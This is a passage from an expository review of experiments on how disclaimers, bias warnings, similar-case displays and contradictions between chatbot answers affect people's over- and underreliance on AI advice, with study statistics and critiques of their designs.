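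The results for the implicit answer show most clearly that reducing overreliance doesn't always make reliance appropriate. When any movement towards the advised number counts as reliance, participants followed unhelpful advice in 57% of cases instead of 85%, a large and significant improvement. But they also followed helpful advice in only 67% of cases instead of 91%. Many evidently skipped the last calculation, and so ignored the advice whether it was good or bad.

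On the LSAT questions, across all conditions, participants' confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. The disclaimer group was the only one whose confidence rose less after adopting wrong advice than after adopting right advice (p = .04, again uncorrected).

In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested a similar disclaimer in 2024 in an upper-year database course at a Canadian university. They had 199 students answer a difficult assignment question alone, then let them revise their answers with the help of a tutor built on GPT-4. For about half of them, the tutor's hidden instructions required it to end each reply with a reminder to check its accuracy.

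The tutor was bad at this question. After using it, students' marks fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Marks fell by 0.05 among students who saw the disclaimer and by 0.14 among the others, a difference just short of significance (p = .06). The students who saw the disclaimer also changed slightly fewer of their answers (1.04 against 1.26, p = .19) and wrote somewhat longer messages to the tutor (26 words against 22, p = .03), perhaps because they were explaining or questioning more.

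The paper recommends disclaimers as an easy way to reduce overreliance. The result is encouraging, but it can't show that students became better at spotting errors. When the tutor's help lowers marks on average, students who use it less will lose fewer marks, even if they distrust its correct and incorrect answers equally. The instruction to add a disclaimer may also have changed the rest of the tutor's replies. No student mentioned the disclaimer in the written feedback, but many asked for citations or other ways to verify an answer.

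Blanchard and colleagues' review summarises two experiments in which warnings had less effect. Kıyak and colleagues gave medical students diagnostic advice from ChatGPT with or without the standard notice that it can make mistakes, and the notice did not change how much the students followed the advice. Spearing and colleagues tested whether disclaimers and information about sources would counter AI-generated misinformation. Participants became more sceptical of AI in general, but the specific false claims influenced them as much as before. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they reviewed.

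### Warnings about a biased AI

Some of the clearest failures come from AI that influences opinions. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an AI assistant that suggested text. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to argue for that side, and more likely to say afterwards that they agreed with it.

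*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, extended this to two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' opinions again moved towards the AI's. This time the researchers also told participants that the AI was biased, some before writing and others afterwards, but co-author Mor Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

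Most participants had not noticed any bias. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, reports that most called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. His explanation, which fits this finding, is that spotting a bad suggestion is a different skill from noticing that one's whole view of a problem has shifted. A writer can reject every sentence the AI offers and still think about the considerations it raised. The warning is about individual suggestions, but the influence may come from all of them together.

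Requarth compares this with a 1997 experiment by B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass at Stanford, in which people played a guessing game against a computer that praised them. Fogg and Nass told some of them, explicitly and repeatedly, that the praise had nothing to do with how well they played. Compared with people who received neutral feedback, they still rated their own performance higher and thought the computer was more competent.

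A warning about bias can work, however, if it gives people a reason to resist. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, with a version of ChatGPT. The chatbot tried to persuade them of the consensus among academic economists. Some of them first read that the model's training data was slanted against their own party. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the other party.

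Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller drop. Among people who had strongly believed the misconception, the share who completely abandoned it fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. In the transcripts, warned participants wrote and argued more rather than disengaging.

If the economists are right, though, the warning increased underreliance, because people resisted a correction they should have accepted. DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested an even-handed notice saying that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to correct this, and that users should treat them as helpful tools, not definitive sources. This notice is much closer to an ordinary disclaimer, and it reduced persuasion significantly less than either partisan warning. People argued back when they thought the AI was on the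 other side, which doesn't show that they had become better at judging its arguments.

### Whether disclaimers raise trust by seeming honest

Some designers worry that a disclaimer might backfire because an AI that admits its limits seems honest. *The Transparency Trap* offers thin evidence for this effect, which it calls a "transparency paradox". Its 52 participants rated short texts on finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer in one of three positions or no disclaimer. Position had no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them, and the evidence for the paradox comes from written answers to open questions at the end of the survey.

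The influence ratings are hard to interpret. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence at an average of 3.12 out of 5 even for texts that had no disclaimer, and at 3.40 for the most effective version. These ratings can't show whether a disclaimer lowered or raised trust.

Larger experiments that measured trust or something close to it found no increase:

- In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, trust in medical AI averaged 6.24 out of 9 among the 81 people who had used the AI after a warning and 6.31 among the 84 who had used it without one.
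- In the classroom experiment, students' trust in the tutor did not differ significantly with and without the disclaimer.
- The online participants whom Bo and colleagues studied rated the advice as no more accurate with the disclaimer than without it, and as somewhat less helpful.
- DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest partisan warning slightly lowered general trust in AI, though an accusation from outside is not the same as an admission by the AI.

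None of these experiments measured whether the AI seemed honest. A disclaimer may well reassure some people and put off others, leaving the average unchanged, and the respondent who said it increased their confidence was presumably telling the truth. But these experiments don't support the paradox as a general claim about how disclaimers affect users, and the trust ratings are mild evidence against it.

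### How often to remind users

A designer who uses reminders has to decide whether to show them once, every hour or on every answer. The effect of this choice appears to be untested for AI advice. None of the experiments above varied how often reminders appeared, and neither did any of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues list in their review.

Comparing these experiments can't show whether the frequency of warnings matters, because the tasks, wording and participants differ too much. A single message before the task helped in one of Vicente and Matute's general-warning experiments and barely helped in the next. A disclaimer on every answer may have helped in the LSAT task and did little in the jar task.

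A proper test would show the same message to one group once, to another at intervals and to a third on every answer. It would need enough answers for people to get used to the message, separate counts for right and wrong answers, and timing unrelated to the AI's errors. Bo and colleagues suggest showing disclaimers only when error rates are particularly high. That may be good design, but the disclaimer's appearance is then a sign that the answer beside it is more likely to be wrong. If it worked better than a constant disclaimer, researchers couldn't tell whether this was because users saw it less often or because it appeared where errors were more likely.

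### Why some warnings worked

Users' ability to do the task alone explains much of the difference between these results. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people without the AI classified about 97% of the samples correctly, while the AI was right about 83% of the time. Under Berger and colleagues' model, a warning that made people 10 percentage points less likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong, would raise their accuracy by about 1.4 points. On the LSAT questions, people's first answers were right 36% of the time and the advice was right 50% of the time, so the same change would lower their accuracy by 1.4 points.

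However, the warned participants in the third experiment still followed the AI on a third of the critical samples, even though they could have classified nearly all of them correctly. People may defer even when they can see the answer, because it takes less effort or because they don't want to be responsible for contradicting the system.

The wording also seems to matter, although few experiments have compared wordings directly. The plain notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not help the medical students, whereas the disclaimer that had some success on the LSAT urged people to verify the answer. More specific information seems to work better still. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people who read where an AI tended to fail became better at finding its errors and relied on it more appropriately in three tasks. Vicente and Matute could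 have given such a warning, since all their AI's mistakes were on samples with nearly equal amounts of the two colours, but their messages did not mention this.

Finally, users have to be able to see the error. In the tissue sample experiment the evidence was in the picture, and even without a warning, more than 80% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes. The database students found mistakes harder to recognise. One wrote that the tutor had given one answer and then corrected itself, "but im not sure what to believe". The people who wrote with the biased assistant could all have written their paragraphs alone, and the warning described the exact problem, but a reasonable argument for one side of a question doesn't look like a mistake.

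## Experiments on showing how the AI decided similar cases

The database students and the people who wrote with a biased assistant had little to compare the AI's output with. Displays of similar cases give users a comparison by showing the AI's decisions on a few similar cases next to its decision on the current one. They often show the correct answers to the similar cases too. The main experiment on these displays had encouraging results, but these may have come more from seeing the correct answers than from seeing the AI's decisions.

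### How the display is built

The software first turns each case into a vector, a list of numbers. In one of Chen and colleagues' two tasks, an AI predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from a census profile with details such as age, working hours and occupation. Age can go into the vector as it is, but occupation needs one-hot encoding, which gives every occupation its own position in the vector and puts a 1 in the position for the person's occupation and a 0 in the others. In the other task, the AI guessed people's professions from online biographies, and the vector recorded the words in each biography but not their order.

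Next the designer chooses a measure of distance. Chen and colleagues used Euclidean distance,

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …],

where x and y are the vectors of two cases. The result depends heavily on the scale of each number. Two people who differ only in occupation are 1.41 apart, while two who differ only by two years of age are 2 apart if the vector gives age in years. Unless the software rescales age, it will consider a nurse more similar to a lorry driver of her own age than to another nurse two years older.

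Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, matched x-rays by cosine similarity, which had agreed best with human ratings in an earlier study. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Suppose one biography contains "patient" twice and "school" once, a second contains "patient" four times and "school" twice, and a third contains "patient" once and "school" twice. The third is closer to the first by Euclidean distance (1.41, against 2.24 for the second), but the second is a perfect match by cosine similarity because it uses the two words in the same proportions as the first.

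The software then retrieves the nearest cases, usually from the AI's training data, where the right answers are on record. AIs tend to make fewer mistakes on their training data than on new cases, so these examples can make an AI look more reliable than it is. Finally, the designer decides whether to show the AI's decision on each example, the right answer, or both. In its design pattern for such displays, Microsoft recommends varied examples and warns against similarity criteria that mean nothing to users.

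Software can also make the comparison itself and show only the result. *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor* (2021) describes a "Trust Score" that measures how well an AI's prediction agrees with that of a second classifier, which bases its prediction on each case's nearest neighbours.

### Two neighbours and their right answers

Chen and colleagues gave 13 people the income task and 13 the biographies. After some practice, participants judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same cases with the AI's prediction and an explanation, thinking aloud. For half of the cases, the explanation showed how much each detail or word had contributed to the prediction. For the other half, it showed the two nearest neighbours, each with the AI's prediction and the correct answer. The AI was right in 62.5% of the cases.

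| Share of right answers | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI with feature explanations | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| AI with similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

When shown similar cases, participants did better than they had alone and better than the AI. The improvement over working alone was significant for biographies (p = .04) but not quite for income (p = .07). Participants must have done more than copy the right answers from the similar cases, which would have given them scores of only 63% for biographies and 60% for income.

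Showing similar cases had an advantage over feature explanations only when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, participants answered correctly 114 out of 130 times with either kind of explanation. When it was wrong, they answered correctly 34 out of 78 times with similar cases and 16 out of 78 times with feature explanations. For the income task, these counts give a d′ of 1.03 with similar cases and 0.17 with feature explanations. Participants shown similar cases were therefore better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, not just more sceptical.

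The next table divides the judgements made with similar cases by how many of the two neighbours the AI had got wrong.

| AI's prediction | Neighbours the AI got wrong | Judgements | Right when alone | Right with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Neither | 33 | 13 | 9 |
| Wrong | One | 22 | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong | Both | 23 | 15 | 20 |
| Right | Neither | 93 | 66 | 87 |
| Right | One | 37 | 22 | 27 |
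| Right | Both | 0 | – | – |

When the AI had been wrong about both of the similar cases shown, participants ended with the right answer in 20 of 23 cases. They had already been right in 15 of these when working alone, so the display can't explain all 20. But they did improve, whereas in the other cases where the AI was wrong, its prediction made them less accurate. Most were eager to discredit the prediction once they saw the two mistakes. This was reasonable, because two mistakes appeared alongside 23 of the 78 wrong predictions and none of the 130 right ones.

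Seeing the AI get one neighbour wrong did not help participants catch its errors. They were right in only 5 of 22 cases. It could hardly have helped, because one wrong neighbour accompanied 28% of the wrong predictions and 28% of the right ones. But it did make participants more sceptical. When they had first disagreed with a right prediction, they switched to the right answer in 21 of 27 cases if the AI had made no mistakes on the neighbours, but in only 5 of 15 if it had made one. So one visible mistake seems to have increased underreliance without reducing overreliance.

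The remaining 33 wrong predictions, 42% of the AI's errors, appeared beside two similar cases that the AI had decided correctly. The display therefore gave no warning sign for these errors, even though it included the ground truth, and participants were right about only 9 of them.

Participants sometimes learned more directly from the similar biographies. One took a person for a psychologist, then noticed that a similar biography mentioned the same organisation, concluded that the organisation was connected with teaching, and switched to "teacher". The five participants who had done worst alone also benefited, with their accuracy rising from 43.8% to 52.5%, although the second figure is based on only 40 judgements.

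Participants did not necessarily notice which explanation helped them. Eleven preferred the feature explanations, ten preferred the similar cases and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred feature explanations had done better with similar cases.

Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory and ask readers to look at the trends instead of the p-values. The counts in the table are small and come from repeated judgements by the same few people. Almost three quarters of the participants used machine learning tools often or considered themselves experts, and having to think aloud may have made them more careful than usual. Nobody saw the AI's predictions without an explanation, so the experiment can't show that similar cases work better than predictions alone.

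Chen and colleagues also deliberately included more AI errors than the models normally made. On new cases, the income model was right 80.8% of the time and the biography model 75.4%. If participants had seen errors at these normal rates, and had responded to right and wrong predictions as they did in the experiment, they would have scored about 80.7% on the income task and 75.8% on the biographies. Those scores are no better than the AI's on income and barely better on biographies, although still better than with feature explanations.

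No direct replication with human participants seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest successor is *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which asks AI models to pretend to be participants in a user study. It gives them census profiles with two nearest neighbours, including the AI's prediction and the ground truth for each. This is an inexpensive way to try out displays, but it can't establish how people respond to them.

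### Past mistakes and differing decisions

The ground truth matters so much because showing the same neighbours without it can have the opposite effect. Suppose the AI predicts that a person earns more than $50,000 and made the same prediction about two similar people, both of whom earn less. With the ground truth, the user sees that the AI was wrong both times and has a strong reason to doubt the current prediction. Without it, the user sees three matching predictions, which look reassuring. The pattern behind the 20 right answers out of 23 could therefore disappear if a designer showed only the AI's decisions.

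The reverse can happen too. If the AI predicts a high income for one neighbour and a low income for the other, its decisions alone look inconsistent, but the ground truth may show that both predictions were right.

Participants may also not have needed the AI's past decisions. One said they trusted the neighbours' true labels more than the AI's predictions. Another rejected the prediction "teacher" because the biography resembled those of two professors in mentioning "sophisticated" art venues. That participant could have reasoned the same way without seeing what the AI predicted for the professors. To find out what each part contributes, an experiment would have to show some people only the AI's decisions on the neighbours, others only the true labels, and others both.

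A few remarks in the think-aloud sessions do concern differing decisions. Some participants, mainly those with machine learning experience, distrusted a prediction when the AI had predicted different outcomes for neighbours of different gender. They took the difference as a sign of bias, which they could notice without knowing the ground truth. But Chen and colleagues don't report how often this happened or whether the predictions were wrong. Users without this background might not think of bias, and those who do may reject correct predictions.

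No published experiment seems to have shown people only an AI's differing decisions on similar cases and then counted how many of its right and wrong outputs they accepted. The evidence on this kind of cue is therefore indirect.

### When the designer fixes the mix of examples

Larger experiments on showing similar cases have been less encouraging. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared nearest neighbours with three other kinds of explanation and with no explanation. In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. In another, 561 people predicted which trees covered an area of forest, which most people know less about. Each participant made 32 predictions and could revise each one after seeing the AI's.

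Chen and colleagues summarise the result by saying there was no evidence that examples improved decisions more than feature explanations did. Wang and Yin's extended study, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested whether explanations helped people understand the AI, recognise its uncertainty and trust it to the right degree. On unfamiliar tasks, many explanations did none of these things. On more familiar tasks, explaining how each feature contributed to the prediction did more of them.

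The contradiction with the smaller study may come from how Wang and Yin chose their examples. According to Chen and colleagues, Wang and Yin showed only neighbours that the AI had classified correctly, always one with the same prediction as the current case and one with a different prediction. None of the examples therefore showed the AI making a mistake. Participants saw the AI decide similar cases differently whether its current prediction was right or wrong. Like a standing disclaimer, a contrast that is always present can't help users tell which outputs are wrong. Only the details of the neighbours could help, and to use them participants had to judge which neighbour the current case resembled more.

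Cabitza and colleagues also fixed the mix of cases, in an experiment on radiology. They asked 16 orthopaedic doctors (10 spine specialists and 6 residents) to look for fractures in 18 x-rays of the spine. After a doctor made a diagnosis, the software retrieved three similar x-rays with verified diagnoses, two that matched the doctor's and one that was the opposite. The software gave no diagnosis of its own. Cabitza and colleagues hoped that doctors would think harder if they had to compare cases and had no answer to accept.

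Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .53). The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses, 11 for the better and 5 for the worse. Cabitza and colleagues estimate that detecting an effect this small would take about 6,000 diagnoses.

Six of the ten specialists became more accurate, but none of the residents did, even though the residents rated the similar cases as more useful than the specialists did. Before seeing any similar cases, the residents had been right more often than the specialists (83% against 76%), so they had less room to improve. When the doctors' confidence changed, it rose about twice as often as it fell. This is only partly good, because two of the three x-rays always supported what the doctor had already decided.

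Some of the matches were misleading. One x-ray showed a fracture that is hard to see on plain images, and the closest matches were x-rays without fractures. Another showed a healthy spine, but the software's closest match showed a fracture. Two images can look alike even when only one contains the small detail that decides the diagnosis.

The experiment can't measure overreliance on an AI's verdict, because the doctors weren't given one. It does show that seeing similar cases with verified answers doesn't always make experts more accurate. Chen and colleagues' software showed the nearest neighbours whatever their labels were, so participants could learn something when two neighbours had the same correct answer. The doctors couldn't learn anything this way, because they would have seen both diagnoses with any x-ray.

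### Showing that a different race changes the prediction

Fairness researchers have come closer to testing the effect of showing users differing decisions without the ground truth. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) had 160 Americans judge a system that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. For some defendants, changing only the defendant's race changed the prediction. Participants saw one of four types of explanation and rated the fairness of six predictions, including two about such defendants.

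One type listed changes that would reverse the prediction. For example, participants read that the system would have considered a defendant called Nolan unlikely to reoffend if he had been white. This is in effect an inconsistency cue with an imaginary second case. The two cases are indisputably similar because they differ only in race, and the user doesn't need to know whether Nolan actually reoffended.

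Participants rated predictions that depended on race as less fair than the others. This difference was significantly larger when they saw how the prediction would change than when they saw a general list of the weight the system gave each feature (p = .02). Showing the change therefore directed criticism at particular cases more effectively, but the effect depended on people's values. About a third of participants considered it fair or neutral to use race to predict crime, and showing them the change didn't lower their ratings in the same way.

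The predictions that participants rated as less fair also deserved doubt because the system was barely confident in them. Race had only a small weight in the system, so it could reverse a prediction only when the other features were almost evenly balanced. In these cases, the system's confidence averaged 52% and never exceeded 54%, where 50% would be a pure guess. If participants had become less willing to accept these predictions, they would have been rejecting the least certain ones. But Dodge and colleagues asked only about fairness, not whether participants believed the predictions. Someone can consider a prediction unfair and still think it is correct.

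Another group saw what had happened to people in the training data whose recorded features were identical to the defendant's. Although this was real evidence about outcomes, participants tended to rate these predictions as the least fair (p = .06 and .08 against the two general types of explanation). One participant complained that the system had compared a defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals", of whom little more than half had reoffended. Others doubted that people with the same few recorded features were really alike.

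For 16% of the cases in the test data, fewer than half of the identical people had the outcome that the system predicted. A user who saw this would have good reason to reject the prediction, not only to call it unfair. Dodge and colleagues treat these cases as a weakness of the explanation because it fails to justify the AI's decision, but they are the most useful cases to show users when the goal is to prevent overreliance.

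### When equally accurate models disagree

A designer can compare two models' predictions for the same person instead of comparing two people. This avoids having to decide which cases are similar. Models with practically the same accuracy often disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found this among medical models and warns that some patients' predictions depend on a random seed, the arbitrary number that starts a model's training. The paper distinguishes this arbitrariness from error, but adds that disagreement can expose otherwise unnoticed mistakes.

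A warning about such disagreement may appear very often, and more often for some groups than for others. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) compared models for predicting violent reoffending that performed within 1% of the best one. These models gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people. If an interface warned of every disagreement, the warning would appear on nearly three quarters of its predictions about African-Americans and would be almost as uninformative as a standing disclaimer. Designers could reduce the number of warnings by comparing fewer models or by showing how many disagree.

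In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of handling an AI's uncertain predictions when these are more common for some groups than others. The predictions can be withheld, leaving the decision to a person, or shown with a warning about the AI's low confidence. Sargeant and colleagues argue from UK discrimination law that both options carry legal risks but that the warning is preferable. Withholding predictions would leave some groups more exposed to unaided human judgement, which has its own biases. The argument depends on decision-makers responding sensibly to the warning, but the paper cites evidence that people struggle to interpret confidence scores.

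*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) develops a theory of what happens when users see how a panel of AIs voted. It gives a formula for working back from disagreement to accuracy. If two AIs answer yes/no questions with the same accuracy p, make independent errors and disagree at a rate δ, then

p = ½ [1 + √(1 − 2δ)].

Two AIs that disagree on 18% of questions would each be right 90% of the time, an estimate that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. But the estimate is too high if the AIs share errors. If half of their errors are shared, as in the earlier example, two AIs that are right 90% of the time disagree on only 9.5% of questions, and the formula gives an accuracy of 95%. The paper proposes, as a hypothesis for experiments to test, that seeing the AIs disagree will make users rely on them too little.

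*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a large field experiment on how decision-makers act when models disagree and nobody tells them. The researchers worked with a selective American university during its 2022 admissions cycle. They built two models to predict from past decisions whether the university would admit an applicant. The models differed only in their training data, with one using a single year of applications and the other two years. They were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

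Among applicants whose two scores differed, showing officers the higher one raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = .21). Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw made little difference to their decisions. If the officers had relied heavily on the score, chance would have decided many applications. They also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university did not use the score as a cut-off at any stage.

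The effect could still matter to applicants. Only about 4% of those whose lower score was shown got in, so the estimated effect is a relative increase of about a tenth, and the margin of error includes an increase of about a quarter. However, there was no sign of an effect among the strongest applicants, those given a 9 or 10 by at least one model.

The officers never saw both scores, so the experiment doesn't test whether knowing about the disagreement would have changed their decisions. It does suggest that there was little overreliance in this office for a notice of the disagreement to correct. A notice might matter more where people follow the score closely, but there it could also lead them to ignore the score for nearly three quarters of applicants, including many whose two scores differed by a single point.

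## Experiments on showing contradictions in a chatbot's answers

Unlike the admissions officers, who couldn't ask for a second score, chatbot users can repeat a question within seconds. In experiments, people who see AI answers contradict each other tend to follow them less. However, they often become as reluctant to follow right answers as wrong ones, unless something on the screen shows which answer is correct.

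### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a score. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The usual formula is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T, the temperature, is a setting that controls how random the draw is.

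Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) report in *One vs. Many* that ChatGPT sometimes named Japan as the country with the highest life expectancy and sometimes Hong Kong, the correct answer for 2023. Suppose a model gives Japan a probability of 60% and Hong Kong 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, Japan's probability rises to 69%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives the wrong answer, Japan. A designer can therefore remove a contradiction by lowering the temperature without making the model more accurate.

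Each token also depends on the ones before it. A reply that begins with Japan will usually continue with plausible reasons for Japan, so a user sees the conflict only by comparing two replies. But a single reply can contradict itself, for example by opening with a wrong "yes" and then giving correct facts that imply "no".

### How software finds the conflicts

Most differences between replies are harmless. Lee and colleagues asked ChatGPT 20 questions about common misconceptions, then repeated each question, reworded it, or asked whether the answer was correct. They compared 60 pairs of replies and found five types of difference. Sometimes the main answers differed, but more often only the supporting details or the wording did, and differences in wording were the most frequent type. Software that flagged every difference would therefore raise many false alarms.

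Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2023), in *RELIC*, describe a system that compares meanings instead:

1. The system asks a language model the same question many times (20 in one example) and shows the user one of the replies.
2. It splits this reply into atomic claims, such as "Rodrigo Hernández is Spanish" and "Rodrigo Hernández plays for Manchester City".
3. It turns each claim into a question, such as "What is Rodrigo's nationality?"
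4. A second model looks for the answer to this question in all the other replies.
5. A third model, trained to judge whether one statement implies or contradicts another, groups answers that mean the same ("Spanish" and "from Spain") and labels each group as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither.

In the small bar above each key phrase, blue represents replies that support the phrase, orange represents replies that contradict it, and empty space represents replies that don't mention the matter. Clicking the bar shows the alternatives and the sentences they came from.

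Errors in the last two steps add up quickly. Checking a reply with 10 claims against 19 other replies takes 190 comparisons. If the software mistook 2% of the pairs that don't conflict for contradictions, it would report about four false contradictions per reply. A bar makes a single contradiction look minor, but a warning triggered by any one contradiction would appear on almost every reply. Cheng and colleagues also caution that few replies may support a true claim.

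Ten people used the system to correct a short biography of Don Featherstone, who designed the pink plastic flamingo. One participant saw that the replies gave birth years from 1920 to 1936, but that more than half gave 1936, and correctly kept that year. The replies were much more consistent about his birthplace, which most gave as Leominster, Massachusetts. Featherstone was born in Worcester, which only one reply supported. The participant noticed the conflict and shortened the claim to "born in Massachusetts". This was a sensible use of the display, but someone who trusted the majority would have kept the error.

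Participants rated the system 5.7 out of 7 for ease of use but 4.6 for their confidence when using it. They all relied mainly on the number of supporting replies, though they treated missing support differently. One deleted any claim that most replies left out, while another kept minor details that nothing contradicted. A third enjoyed editing the text until the orange bars turned blue, which is risky because blue means only that the text matches what the model usually writes. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the display led people to catch more errors.

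Designers could also reduce the comparison to a single score, but users may misunderstand it. In Warren and colleagues' interviews, some people thought a confidence percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. In their experiment with 5,151 people, indicators of confidence and sources slightly changed perceptions of a chatbot, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Villavicencio and colleagues considered scoring each reasoning step by comparing several replies, but their pilot tests suggested that users found uncertainty stated by the model easier to interpret.

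### Contradictions within an explanation

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of 48 cases, and participants still ended up agreeing with it in 9 of them. Those who noticed a contradiction often kept asking. One asked whether Tesla's first car came out before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006, so the participant checked individual facts over three more rounds and reached the right answer. By contrast, some participants became more confident after ChatGPT gave the same answer several times.

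The researchers then suggested follow-up prompts, including asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong, but participants changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases.

In a later preregistered experiment, 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions with access to replies from a fictional AI called Theta. Half the replies were wrong. Each reply came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

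| Theta's reply | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The negative values mean that participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Kim and colleagues chose surprising facts that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, so the wrong answers tended to seem more plausible. Agreement also includes people who would have given the same answer without Theta.

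Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly in 37% of cases, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers in 69.7% of cases when the explanation contradicted itself and in 83.3% when it didn't (p = .002). With no explanation, they agreed in about 73% of cases, and the difference between this and 69.7% could be due to chance. A visible contradiction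 therefore seems to have cancelled the explanation's added persuasive effect without making people much more sceptical than they were when given only an answer.

This comparison is weaker than the rest of the experiment. The contradictions occurred naturally in the AI's text rather than being assigned at random, and all 155 observations come from three questions. Participants may have found those questions easier for other reasons. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would also have put people off right answers.

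The three explanations also contained the facts needed to correct them. Readers could answer the question about Brazil from the population figures. In another explanation, the chatbot said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. In the third, it said that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, then mentioned echidnas. Participants who noticed the contradiction could usually tell which statement was right, but someone who sees only the answers "Japan" and "Hong Kong" can't.

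Nothing on the screen drew attention to these contradictions, and participants still agreed with about 70% of the wrong answers that contained them. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to detect and highlight contradictions, but no published experiment seems to have tested this. Highlighting could help people who overlook the numbers, though the software would have to do the division to detect the problem with Brazil. It could also reassure users about the rest of the text, as may have happened in Villavicencio and colleagues' study. Blanchard and colleagues list noticeable inconsistencies among the cues with more reliable effects, but the study they cite for this is Kim and colleagues'.

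### Two or three answers to one question

In an earlier experiment on showing people several complete answers, Lee and colleagues asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. After answering, participants read one, two or three AI-generated passages and answered three questions about the content. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. Eighteen people read each possible sequence of right and wrong passages.

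People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable. Many said they had read more carefully, and one wrote that the different answers "made me think more about what the text was saying". Others chose whichever passage seemed more logical or fluent, or went with what most of the passages said.

The paper also reports that conflict improved comprehension, at least with two passages. But average scores were similar with and without conflict, and the improvement appeared only when the researchers adjusted for other factors, including the share of passages that were right. With two passages, this adjustment can't isolate the effect of conflict, because two passages conflict exactly when one is right and the other wrong. Readers of conflicting passages may have scored better than readers of two wrong ones simply because they had seen the right answer. With three passages, the effect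 of conflict can be separated from that of the share of right passages, and conflict had no significant effect.

When all the passages agreed with each other but not with the participant, 36 of 38 people who had been wrong (95%) switched to the right answer, and 18 of 19 who had been right (95%) switched to the wrong one. When three passages were split two to one, 27 of 38 people (71%) adopted a correct majority answer and 11 of 16 (69%) adopted an incorrect one. The groups are small, but this looks like blanket scepticism, because people followed the split passages less often whether the majority was right or wrong.

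Lee and colleagues recommend showing one answer when a model is more than 90% accurate and two when it is less accurate. Their simulations don't clearly support this cutoff, since the estimated benefit to comprehension of showing two answers grew as accuracy rose. Their better argument for showing one is that reading a second is rarely worth the effort when the first is nearly always right.

### When separate AIs disagree

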